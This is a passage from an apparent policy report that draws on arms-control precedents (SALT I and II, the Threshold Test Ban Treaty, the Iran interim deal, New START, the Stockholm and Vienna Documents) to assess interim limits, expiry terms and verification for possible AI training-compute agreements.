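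## A time-limited interim agreement: the 1972 SALT I freeze

A preparatory commission can count a country's chips before a treaty enters into force, but it can't limit what anyone does with them. States that want limits sooner can sign a smaller interim agreement that lasts a few years while they negotiate the full treaty. An interim agreement sets its own limits, so unlike provisional application, it doesn't need a finished treaty.

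The best-known example is the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers for five years. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) calls it "a holding action" to give the two countries time for further talks. The freeze broadly held, but both countries added warheads quickly while it was in force.

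### What the two countries froze

The agreement counted launchers, not missiles or warheads. On land, a launcher was a silo or pad for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). At sea, it was a launch tube on a submarine. Neither country could start building fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, though each could finish those already under construction. The Department of State reported these numbers to President Nixon:

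| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, including those under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers allowed without replacement | 656 | 740 |
| Both together | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

To go above 656 submarine launchers for the United States or 740 for the Soviet Union, a country had to give up one older launcher for each new one. The United States could trade in 54 old ICBM launchers and reach 710. A country had to start dismantling the old launchers by the time the new submarine began sea trials. Each side could move launchers from land to sea, but its total would stay about the same.

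The two sides could also modernise their missiles. They agreed not to increase silo dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent, but a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper has 52 percent more volume.

The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed not to turn launchers for light missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones, but they never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The American delegation announced that it would count any missile significantly larger than the biggest light one then in service. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missile it replaced. This did not break the agreement, because Moscow had never accepted the American definition. Negotiators who can't agree on what counts as a training run could easily have the same problem.

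The agreement had no inspectors. Each country monitored the other with satellites and other remote tools of its own, known as national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's tools or deliberately hide launchers from them. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, discussed doubts about compliance in private. In 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling about 40 old launchers. It admitted this in the Commission and agreed not to start sea trials of more replacement submarines until it had caught up. That was a good result for a body with no power to punish, though the violation was small and easy to see from space.

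The Soviet delegation proposed respecting the limits during the 130 days between signature and entry into force. An interim agreement on AI would need a similar understanding, because even a short wait would leave time for training runs above the cap.

### Why they chose a freeze

The talks had stalled over what to limit. According to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) (SALT II)*, the Soviet Union wanted to discuss only missile defences, while the United States insisted on at least beginning to limit offensive weapons. In May 1971 the two sides settled on a treaty for defences and a partial limit on offensive missiles.

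Secret American notes from about May 1972, published in the National Security Archive's *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, explain why the offensive part was only a freeze. The Soviet Union had apparently rejected reductions to equal numbers, "particularly in the light of our warhead superiority". It had more launchers and was still building them, so equal launcher numbers would have ended its lead while leaving the United States ahead in warheads. The two sides also disagreed about which aircraft to count, and left bombers out.

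A freeze also required the United States to give up very little. It had no plans for more land-based launchers, and its next missile submarine would not be ready before 1978. According to the notes, the agreement "does not affect the things we are doing". The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, but the agreement limited it to 62.

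If that forecast was right, the freeze stopped about 20 submarines from being built. But officials wrote the notes to help sell the agreement to Congress, so they had a reason to choose a high forecast. They admitted that the Soviet Union might not have planned to build more ICBMs anyway.

Critics thought the United States was making concessions in return for a promise. In testimony republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), one of them called the supporters' case "basically promissory", meaning it depended on this agreement leading to better ones. That is a fair objection to any interim agreement, because governments can't know when they sign whether the fuller treaty will follow.

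### More warheads on the same launchers

The largest gap in the freeze was that it did not limit multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States had begun deploying MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s.

Both sides had proposed limits on MIRVs. The United States wanted to restrict testing and deployment, which it thought it could verify best. The Soviet Union wanted to restrict production and deployment but, by the American account, refused the on-site inspections needed to check production. A ban on testing would have kept the Soviet Union from developing a technology that the United States already had. The agreement therefore contained no limit on MIRVs.

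The briefing notes show how much room the freeze left for adding warheads. The United States planned to raise the number of warheads on its Minuteman force from about 1,100 to about 2,100 by putting new missiles in existing silos. Each new Poseidon missile carried about ten warheads, so a submarine with 16 tubes could carry about 160.

Estimates of the total arsenals vary with the counting method. By rough Pentagon counts, the United States had about 5,700 strategic warheads and bombs in 1972 and 8,500 in 1977, an increase of almost half. The Soviet total rose by 60%, from about 2,500 to 4,000. These figures include weapons on bombers, which the freeze did not cover, so they only approximate the growth within its limits.

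The freeze did not limit missile accuracy either. Against an underground silo, halving a warhead's typical miss distance helps about as much as making its explosion eight times larger. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, recounts that a CIA official told colleagues in October 1972, the month the freeze entered into force, that the Soviet Union was developing a "big new" missile. By 1974 American defence officials feared that accurate Soviet missiles with several warheads each could destroy most of the Minuteman force in a surprise attack.

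The history concludes that leaving MIRVs and modernisation unlimited made the arms race worse. This is plausible but hard to prove, because the American MIRV programme began before the freeze and would have continued without it. The freeze did make extra warheads more attractive, since neither country could build more launchers to cover more targets.

### Launchers and training compute

A cap on training compute would have a similar gap. Launchers were easy to count, and so, in principle, are chips and operations. Better training methods, like MIRVs, let developers get more from a quantity that the agreement holds fixed. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use, developers would get ten times as much from each operation in about two years and one month, roughly the gain from putting ten warheads on a missile instead of one.

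The comparison fails in several ways, and most of them make AI the harder case:

- A missile can lift only so much weight, which limits how many warheads it can carry. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on training methods.
- Countries had to flight-test MIRVs, and their rivals could watch the tests. A company can test a training method inside an ordinary data centre.
- MIRVs helped only countries that already had long-range missiles. A better training method can spread through a published paper, after which smaller companies can train models that once required a huge cluster.
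- Unused silos earned nobody any money. AI chips do, so their owners would have a commercial reason to press for the end of a cap.

The launcher freeze did nothing to slow work on MIRVs, but a training cap might have the advantage of slowing research into better methods, because researchers often need large training runs to find out whether a method works at scale. It is unclear how much the cap would slow them, since they can also learn a lot from small runs.

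The bargain would also be different. In 1972 each side led in something, so an unequal freeze could look fair to both. The United States now probably leads China in both advanced chips and models, so China could object that a freeze on existing chips, like a baseline date, would lock in the American lead. An equal cap on the size of both countries' training runs would be easier for China to accept.

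### The expiry in October 1977

Negotiations on a fuller treaty, SALT II, began in November 1972 and were still under way when the freeze was due to expire on 3 October 1977. On 23 September the United States declared it would take no action inconsistent with the Interim Agreement while the talks continued, as long as the Soviet Union showed similar restraint. The Soviet Union made a matching declaration two days later.

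The Carter administration treated its declaration as a statement of policy rather than a new agreement, so it did not ask Congress for another vote like the one in 1972. From 3 October the launcher limits were a political commitment that either government could have dropped without breaking the expired agreement. The two leaders did not sign SALT II until June 1979, more than a year and a half later.

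In a statement reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), the American delegation tried to make the deadline matter by warning that the United States could be justified in leaving the ABM Treaty if there was no fuller agreement within five years. The five years passed without one, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002. A threat to abandon one useful agreement because another is late is not very convincing, since carrying it out would make both sides worse off.

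It helped that neither government had much to gain from ending the freeze that autumn. In 1972 American officials expected new weapons, including a new submarine and the B-1 bomber, to be ready when it expired. But Carter cancelled the B-1 in June 1977, and the first of the new submarines did not enter service until 1981. The declarations might have been harder to obtain if a dozen new submarines had been ready. AI companies with finished data centres would have that kind of capacity ready to use when a training cap expired.

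### The 2013 freeze on Iran's nuclear programme

Iran agreed to another time-limited freeze, the Joint Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States in Geneva on 24 November 2013. It was a political commitment, so no legislature had to ratify it. It took effect on 20 January 2014, 57 days after it was agreed, for a renewable term of six months.

Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while bombs typically need about 90%. Iran had been enriching some of its uranium to nearly 20%, which takes most of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Under the plan, it stopped enriching above 5%. It also had to dilute half of its 20% stock and convert the rest to a form that was harder to enrich further. It could not add centrifuges, the machines that enrich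 uranium, or start its unfinished reactor at Arak.

In return, the other governments suspended some sanctions, including those on petrochemicals and gold, and released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen money in instalments. If Iran had broken the freeze, they could have withheld the next instalment. The 1972 agreement had no comparable reward that either country could withhold while keeping the limits in place.

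Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit the two main enrichment plants daily and gained access to centrifuge workshops. By July 2014 they had confirmed that Iran no longer had any 20% uranium in the gaseous form used for enrichment. In November Iran fed uranium into a new type of centrifuge, but stopped after the United States objected.

The negotiators needed much more than six months:

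| Decision | New end date |
|---|---|
| Original plan | 20 July 2014 |
| July 2014 | 24 November 2014 |
| November 2014 | 30 June 2015 |
| Late June and early July 2015 | A few days at a time |
| 14 July 2015 | Start of the full deal's limits, on 16 January 2016 |

The full deal of July 2015 restricted Iran's programme further and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, added extensive new monitoring. The freeze was meant to last six months but had lasted almost two years by the time the new limits began. The freeze is the better model for AI in one important respect, because it had inspectors from the start. But Iran already had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, whose inspectors knew the main sites and visited them regularly, and AI has no such inspectorate. Iran was also under heavy sanctions that it badly wanted lifted, and neither the United States nor China would come to AI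 talks under similar pressure.

Not every freeze leads to a better agreement. The 1994 deal that froze North Korea's plutonium facilities collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused the country of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb.

### Preparing for the day a cap expires

Finke considers a fixed time limit the easiest ending for an AI agreement to verify, since nobody can dispute the date. It also has good precedents and could serve as a stopgap while experts work out better conditions for relaxing the limits. Its weakness is that the date is unrelated to whether AI has become safer.

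A known expiry date also gives companies something to prepare for and lobby about. The 1972 briefing notes are good evidence that this concern is realistic. In them, American officials were pleased that their programmes would "begin to mature about the time the current agreements are up for review", and expected this to strengthen their position in the next talks. They saw preparing for expiry as sensible bargaining, and an AI company might well see it the same way.

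If a five-year cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations expired when a company had a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips ready, the cluster could perform about 800 times the capped number of operations in 100 days. If methods had also become three times as efficient each year, each operation would achieve as much as 243 did when the agreement began. The resulting model would match one that would have needed almost 200,000 times the capped amount of compute at the start. Progress might be slower under a cap, but even a small fraction of that jump would be alarming.

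The negotiators could limit this jump by capping the number of chips in each data centre as well as the size of training runs. They could also phase out the limits, for instance by letting the cap rise no more than threefold in any six months after expiry. Finke also envisages gradual increases. Alternatively, the limits could continue automatically until one side gave notice, which would write the 1977 understanding into the agreement from the start. Otherwise, a government that wanted large training runs to resume would only have to prolong the talks until the limits expired.

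Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, rather than the six months required in 1972. The shorter notice would let signatories respond if a country outside the agreement started building a large data centre.

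### How long a term?

Five years is a long time in AI. If capability doubles every four months, five years contain 15 doublings, or growth of about 33,000-fold. To choose a shorter term, negotiators could decide how much growth they would accept before revising the limits. If they would accept growth by a factor k, and the relevant quantity doubles every D months, the longest sensible term is

T = D × log<sub>2</sub> k

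| Growth accepted | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days | Threefold growth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 4 times | 8 months | 13 months | 15 months |
| 8 times | 12 months | 19 months | 23 months |

The last column fits a training cap best because the threefold rate covers only improvements in methods, which would continue under a cap. The faster rates describe progress when compute grows freely, which a cap would prevent. A government willing to let the cap become four times looser would need to revise it after about 15 months.

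But negotiators need longer than that. SALT II took more than six and a half years from the first session to signature. The Iran talks took almost 20 months after the interim deal, and the full deal did not need ratification. A treaty with the median lag would need another 22 months after signature. If an AI freeze lasted only a year, governments would probably have to renew it several times before a treaty could replace it, and each renewal would give opponents another chance to end it.

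However, the parties could keep Finke's five years for the agreement as a whole and reset the cap every year. If they failed to agree on a new cap, it would automatically fall to a third of its previous level, which should roughly offset a year of improvement in methods. A company that wanted a higher cap would then have to persuade both governments to raise it, instead of persuading one of them to block a reduction.

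## Keeping to unratified treaties: SALT II and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union kept an expiring freeze going with matching declarations. By then they were already keeping to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which neither had ratified, and from 1979 they did the same with SALT II.

A government that keeps to an unratified treaty follows the signed limits as declared policy, with no legal duty to follow the treaty as a whole. The government needs no vote or new text to do this, and it can stop without breaking international law, unlike a government that has agreed to apply a treaty provisionally. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to SALT II's ceilings for seven years and to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit for more than fourteen.

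### SALT II's ceilings

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. It limited launchers for long-range missiles and heavy bombers, with lower ceilings for missiles carrying several warheads. The Christian Science Monitor's *Understanding the forces behind the SALT II controversy* gives those lower ceilings, and Reagan's *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1986) gives most of the 1979 figures.

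| What counted | Ceiling | US in 1979 | USSR in 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles, plus bombers with cruise missiles | 1,320 | about 1,050 | about 750 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles | 1,200 | about 1,050 | about 750 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles on land | 820 | 550 | about 600 |

The three lower ceilings were higher than either country's existing forces. Reagan complained that the treaty therefore provided for a build-up, since the United States planned to have no more than the 550 land-based missiles it already had.

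Only the overall ceiling required much of a cut, nearly all of it by the Soviet Union, which would have had to give up 254 launchers or bombers to reach 2,250. It never did, because the treaty never entered into force. The New Republic's *Why to Comply* (1985) pointed out that Reagan could have obtained a one-sided Soviet reduction simply by ratifying the treaty.

### Seven years of observance

After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to stop considering SALT II. During the 1980 campaign Reagan called the treaty "fatally flawed", and as president he made clear that he would not ratify it. That probably ended the American duty under Article 18, so the United States was keeping to the limits only as a matter of policy.

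In May 1982 Reagan decided not to undercut SALT II as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Moscow made a similar policy commitment, according to a paper at the Reagan Library. Reagan gave his reasons in a secret 1985 order, published by the Office of the Historian as *National Security Decision Directive 173*. He wanted a better treaty, knew it would take time to negotiate, and thought that keeping to the old limits in the meantime would not harm American security.

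For several years the policy cost the United States very little under SALT II. That changed when its new Trident submarines, with 24 launch tubes each, began to fill the ceiling of 1,200. By 1985 the country had 550 multiple-warhead missiles on land, 31 older submarines with 16 tubes each and six Tridents:

550 + (31 × 16) + (6 × 24) = 1,190

The seventh Trident would have raised the total to 1,214. Reagan therefore had the navy take an older submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, out of service in September 1985, which brought the total down to 1,198. His arms control director, Kenneth Adelman, had wanted to store the submarine instead of dismantling it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *REAGAN*.

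The eighth Trident submarine was due to begin sea trials in May 1986. On 27 May Reagan announced that the United States would retire two more old submarines, bringing the missile total back to 1,190, but would no longer follow the SALT limits. The combined ceiling of 1,320 on missiles and bombers carrying cruise missiles left room for 130 of these bombers. The United States exceeded it on 28 November 1986, when it put the 131st into service.

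SALT II would have expired on 31 December 1985 even if both countries had ratified it, so they kept to it for almost eleven months longer than it would have required.

### The breaches Washington alleged

Reagan gave Soviet violations as his main reason for stopping. The most serious accusation under SALT II concerned the SS-25 missile. The treaty allowed each country one new type of land-based long-range missile, and the Soviet Union had already chosen the SS-24. It said the SS-25 was a modernised version of an older missile, which the treaty allowed if the main measurements stayed within 5% of the original's. The United States thought the changes were too large.

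The two countries also disagreed about telemetry, the radio signals that a missile sends back during a test. A rival that can read them can estimate the missile's size and payload. SALT II banned encryption only when it impeded verification, so the two sides could argue about how much was allowed.

In the same list, Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating the ABM Treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. He also thought it "likely" that the Soviet Union had exceeded the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit, a claim that depended on some poor seismology.

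These accusations mostly concerned the quality of missiles and whether the United States could monitor them. The 1985 order listed only unresolved concerns about the total number of launchers and bombers. Reagan said in 1986 that Soviet forces had grown to within a few launchers of the 820 and 1,200 ceilings, but he did not accuse the Soviet Union of exceeding either. Meanwhile, the number of warheads on Soviet ballistic missiles rose from about 7,000 to more than 9,000.

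### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. From 31 March 1976, it was to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified it by that date, but both agreed informally to keep to the limit, according to PBS News Hour's *International Treaties* (2010).

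Weapons designers had almost 21 months' notice of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's starting date, and they used it to test larger weapons before the limit applied. In the first three months of 1976, the United States carried out several tests of more than 200 kilotons. AI companies that knew when a cap would start could likewise hurry to finish their largest training runs before then.

Designers can't predict a bomb's yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The allowance was sensible, but it didn't help them decide whether a breach had happened.

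### Why lawful tests looked like violations

Each country estimated the other's yields from seismic waves recorded far away. American scientists knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada and could compare them with the magnitudes that distant stations recorded. But the deep rock under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is colder and harder, so an explosion there registers roughly 0.35 magnitude units higher than one of the same yield in Nevada.

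Suppose the true difference is b and analysts subtract only c. Using the slope of 0.75 from the yield formula in the discussion of North Korea's tests, they overestimate the yield by a factor of

10<sup>(b − c)/0.75</sup>

The table applies this to three Soviet tests that would all have been lawful.

| True yield | Estimate with no correction | Estimate with a correction of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kilotons | 146 kilotons | 79 kilotons |
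| 100 kilotons | 293 kilotons | 158 kilotons |
| 150 kilotons | 439 kilotons | 238 kilotons |

With no correction, a test at the limit looks almost three times as large as it is. A correction of 0.2 removes much of the error, but a 100-kiloton test still looks like a small violation.

In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) concluded that errors of this kind had led to false claims of Soviet cheating. Internal Defense Department studies had shown the difference between the sites in the early 1970s, but the US government did not accept that it existed until 1977, and then chose corrections that were too small.

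Correcting the average does not remove the scatter between individual tests. Critics of the treaty cited a factor-of-two uncertainty, meaning that a 150-kiloton test could be estimated at anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons. Seismologists thought they could reduce this to a factor of about 1.3 (roughly 115 to 195 kilotons) if they could calibrate their methods at the Soviet site.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty required each country to give the other data on the geology of its test sites and the yields of some past explosions, but only when they exchanged ratifications. The United States would not ratify because it doubted that it could verify the treaty's limit on yields, so it could not get the data that would have settled much of that doubt. An AI treaty should avoid this problem by requiring countries to exchange calibration data at signature.

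### The 1988 experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to measure large Soviet tests on site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians put a cable in a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from one end. A larger explosion shortens the cable faster.

In 1987 weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva to help with the dispute, and the two governments agreed to measure one explosion at each other's test site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The explosions took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. After the second, the White House claimed that CORRTEX, the cable method it preferred, was effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The White House was not neutral, since it was promoting that method. The experiment also gave seismologists explosions of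 known size at both sites, which helped them regardless of CORRTEX's merits.

A new protocol in June 1990 allowed each country to measure on site the yield of any test the other planned above 50 kilotons, and to send inspectors to examine the rock for any test planned above 35 kilotons. The US Senate consented unanimously on 25 September, according to van der Vink and Paine, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test in October, and the United States stopped testing in 1992, so inspectors had very little time to use the rules, which had taken years to negotiate.

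### What the informal arrangements lacked

Both countries could check the main SALT II ceilings without each other's help, because satellites can see silos and submarines under construction. They could also detect every large nuclear test. If one country stopped complying, the other could respond in kind by building or testing more.

The United States and the Soviet Union had much more trouble with anything they had to infer. SALT II came with agreed figures for each country's forces, but the provisions for updating them never took effect. Inspectors could have measured an SS-25 missile or the rock under a test site, but neither country had to admit them.

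The countries could discuss their complaints in the Standing Consultative Commission, which had dealt well with a small Soviet delay in 1976. By 1985 Reagan complained that years of effort there and elsewhere had produced neither explanations nor corrections. The Commission could not rule on who was right, so each government still judged the other's compliance and its own.

### New START after February 2026

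The most recent case, New START, concerns an expired treaty, so it is closer to the 1977 declarations than to SALT II. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits. It refused inspections and stopped sharing data, and the United States then withheld its own data.

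The United States could still roughly judge Russia's compliance. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that in January 2025 the State Department thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but had high confidence that it had not done so on a large scale. A country probably can't expect much more precision than that without inspectors.

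Russia's Foreign Ministry had its own complaint, that the United States had wrongly stopped counting 56 submarine launchers and 41 bombers it had converted, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The two governments never settled the dispute while the treaty was in force, and when it expired, they lost the commission where they could have discussed it.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government had not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Officials reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi (Liang 2026, *New START Expires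 As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Asked about such a deal on 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, replied, "I know of no such agreement" (RFE/RL).

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had already told parliament that his country would keep to the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. Only Russia has made a promise, and it is conditional, so this arrangement is weaker than the one that kept SALT II's limits in effect.

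The United States was below New START's limit of 1,550 warheads when the treaty expired. It had about 1,370 warheads on missiles in February, according to a summary of independent estimates in Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год*. New START counted each nuclear bomber as one warhead, which brings the total to a little over 1,400. But the United States also had roughly 1,900 warheads in storage. Its 400 Minuteman missiles carry one warhead each, and adding two to each would put the country far above the limit. The Air Force said it was ready to add warheads if ordered, although The War Zone reports that some missiles would need new parts and that the time and cost are unclear.

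It is uncertain whether the United States has started to expand its nuclear arsenal. In February, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. But in October, Howard (2026) wrote in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* that each submarine still had 20 of its 24 tubes in use. Howard is a US naval officer, but her article was about future submarines, so it doesn't quite rule out Semafor's report.

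By October the two countries had no regular talks on strategic weapons, according to Vedomosti. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump, Putin and Xi promised a dialogue on nuclear risks at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, but announced no limits. The year Putin offered ends in February 2027.

### Restraint or low cost?

One way to test whether a limit restrained governments is to look at what they gave up and what they did once they were free of it. By this test, there is little evidence that SALT II restrained the United States. The treaty's ceilings first required the country to give up a submarine in September 1985, and that submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, was old. The next two needed new reactor fuel that Reagan did not think was worth buying. In May 1986 he announced the end of the policy of keeping to the treaty, but even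 then he expected no appreciable growth in the number of American strategic weapons.

The Soviet record is somewhat better evidence of restraint. The New Republic reported that Moscow had been dismantling old weapons as it deployed new ones, to stay under the treaty's overall ceiling, and that even the Reagan administration acknowledged this. Moscow also kept the SS-18, its largest missile, to the ten warheads that SALT II allowed, although American analysts thought it could carry many more. But old missiles are expensive to maintain, and Moscow would have retired some anyway. In December 1986, after the United States had exceeded the limits, the Soviet Union said it would keep to them for the time being, which suggests that they weren't constraining it much.

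The test limit ended the much larger explosions that both countries had been carrying out before 1976, but it did not stop them from building larger bombs. In 1983 the United States introduced the B83, which had a yield of 1.2 megatons, eight times the limit, after testing the design at lower power. AI researchers similarly use small training runs to predict the results of larger ones.

The same doubt applies to Russia's current position. Some analysts think Moscow wants to avoid an expensive arms race while it pays for its war in Ukraine, according to Newsmax's *Russia Says It Won't Breach Limits of Expired Nuclear Treaty* (2026).

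Restraint has some value even when it requires little sacrifice. A government that knows its rival will stay below 1,200 missiles has less reason to plan for 2,000, so both sides may build fewer than they otherwise would have out of fear. This effect is hard to measure, but it is the best argument that SALT II did more than record what the two countries already wanted.

### AI limits that need no new verification

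If the United States and China signed an AI treaty and chose to follow it before ratification, they could start only with limits that each could already check from outside. The table is a rough guide to those limits.

| Possible limit | What a rival could already see | Likely dispute | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new computing site above a stated power | Buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Whether neighbouring buildings are one site | Yes |
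| No publishing of very capable models for anyone to download | The model, once it is online | How to measure capability | Yes |
| A cap on each country's total number of AI chips | Some sales records and large sites | Smuggled chips and small sites | Partly |
| A cap on training compute | Almost nothing | Whether a run took place at all | No |
| A ban on research into better training methods | Published papers | Secret research | No |

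The cap on training compute does badly because large training runs are hard to distinguish from ordinary work. A satellite might show that a large cluster was switched on, but not that it had spent an afternoon training a forbidden model.

A ceiling on the size of new sites is much closer to SALT II's ceilings on launchers. Data centres take months to build, and each country could watch the other's being built. Negotiators should state the ceiling in megawatts, because the seismic dispute arose partly from having to convert what instruments measured into what the treaty limited. A hypothetical 100-megawatt site has about 71,000 chips if it uses 1.4 kilowatts per chip, and about 91,000 if more efficient equipment cuts that to 1.1 kilowatts. Analysts who assumed 1.1 kilowatts when the true figure was 1.4 would overcount the chips by more than a quarter, but could still be right about the site's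 power.

A ban on publishing powerful models would be even easier to check, because any violation would be public. It would not stop companies from training such models and keeping them private. It would also affect the two countries unequally if one country's companies published more of their best work than the other's.

Even a suitable limit might not last. In 1979 the United States was about 12.5% below SALT II's ceiling for multiple-warhead missiles, and it took six years to reach it. If the largest AI training runs keep growing four to five times a year, companies would close the same gap in about a month. Governments might promise to observe a ceiling set just above their companies' plans, but they would very soon have to decide whether to enforce it.

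Governments that wanted to observe an unratified AI treaty would need the power to do so. To stay within SALT II's limits, Reagan could order the navy to retire a submarine, because the government owned it. An American president who wanted the country to observe an unratified limit on data centres would need either a law or the consent of the companies building them.

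## Political commitments between states, with and without inspection

When the United States and the Soviet Union kept to SALT II by choice, neither had to admit inspectors. But states can also agree to inspections without a treaty. In September 1986, 35 countries, including both superpowers, agreed to announce their large military exercises in Europe and to let each other's officers inspect them at short notice. This was a political commitment, so it needed no ratification, and it took effect a little over three months later.

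In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents also made political commitments, without any inspection, to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. These commitments probably removed far more weapons than most treaties have, but nobody outside Russia knows whether it kept all its promises.

### The Stockholm Document

A large exercise can hide preparations for an invasion. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an earlier political commitment among the same 35 countries, therefore called for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. It only encouraged states to invite observers, and it covered only a 250-kilometre strip of the Soviet Union. The Stockholm Document of 1986 had much stricter rules and covered Soviet territory as far as the Urals. The table follows the OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986).

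| Size of exercise | What the state had to do |
|---|---|
| 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Give written notice 42 days ahead and list the exercise in a yearly calendar |
| 17,000 troops | Also invite up to two observers from every other state |
| More than 40,000 troops | Not hold it unless the calendar sent out by the previous 15 November included it |
| More than 75,000 troops | Not hold it unless the state had announced it a further year ahead |

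Amphibious landings and parachute drops had lower thresholds, 3,000 troops for notice and 5,000 for observers.

A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The other state had to agree within 24 hours and let up to four inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. It could dispute the reasons for the request, but this could not delay the visit. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect by land or air, and had to send their report to all 35 countries.

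No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state, but it could not refuse an inspection within those limits. The states also agreed not to use their alliances to evade inspection, for example by having an ally use up the quota.

The rules had two large exceptions. Inspectors could not enter military installations or other sensitive sites. If troops got no advance warning of an exercise, their government had to announce it only when it began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours.

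No legislature had to approve the document. The British government published it as an official paper in November 1986 and put copies in the House of Commons library, according to Hansard (1986), but did not need Parliament's consent. The document took effect on 1 January 1987, 101 days after the delegates adopted it. The old Helsinki rules still applied to exercises that began in the first 42 days of the year, though states promised to follow the new ones as far as they could.

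### The first inspection, near Minsk

In 1987 the Soviet Union announced an exercise of 15,000 troops near Minsk. That was enough troops to require notice but too few to require observers. American intelligence suspected the true number was higher because the exercise included parts of a tank division and a motorised rifle division, so the United States asked to inspect.

The Soviet authorities agreed almost immediately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stockholm Accord Permits Each Side to View Maneuvers* (1987). Four American officers flew in from Frankfurt, picked up a Soviet navigator on the way, and spent two days travelling by Soviet jeep and helicopter. They did not enter any command posts, but they saw enough to conclude that the exercise was no larger than announced. The Soviet Union later inspected an exercise in Turkey.

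Routine observation also went smoothly. Between April and October, about 30 NATO officers watched nine Warsaw Pact exercises and about 40 Warsaw Pact officers watched eight NATO ones. A West German officer admitted that NATO had not learned much about the other side's forces, but he thought it mattered more that both sides had followed the rules "with no hitches and no arguments or difficulties".

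### The Vienna Documents and Russia's retreat

The same group of countries, which grew to 57, replaced the Stockholm rules with the Vienna Document of 1990 and revised it in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. It is still only politically binding. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) describes the current rules:

- Each December, states exchange data on their forces, including their organisation, manpower and major weapons.
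- Other states can check the data by visiting units. A country must accept between one and 15 of these evaluation visits a year, depending on how many units it has.
- The threshold for notice is now 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and the threshold for observers is 13,000 troops or 300 tanks.
- The quota of three inspections a year is unchanged.
- A state worried by another's military activity can ask for an explanation, and then for a meeting.

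From 1992 to 2012, states carried out about 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits under the Vienna Document, apparently each year, according to the online encyclopedia article of the same name. This source is weak, but even half as many would be impressive for an agreement that was not legally binding.

Russia easily avoided scrutiny while staying within the wording of the rules. From 2013 it held many large exercises without warning its own troops, which the exception allowed. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, just below the threshold for inviting observers. Western estimates were several times higher.

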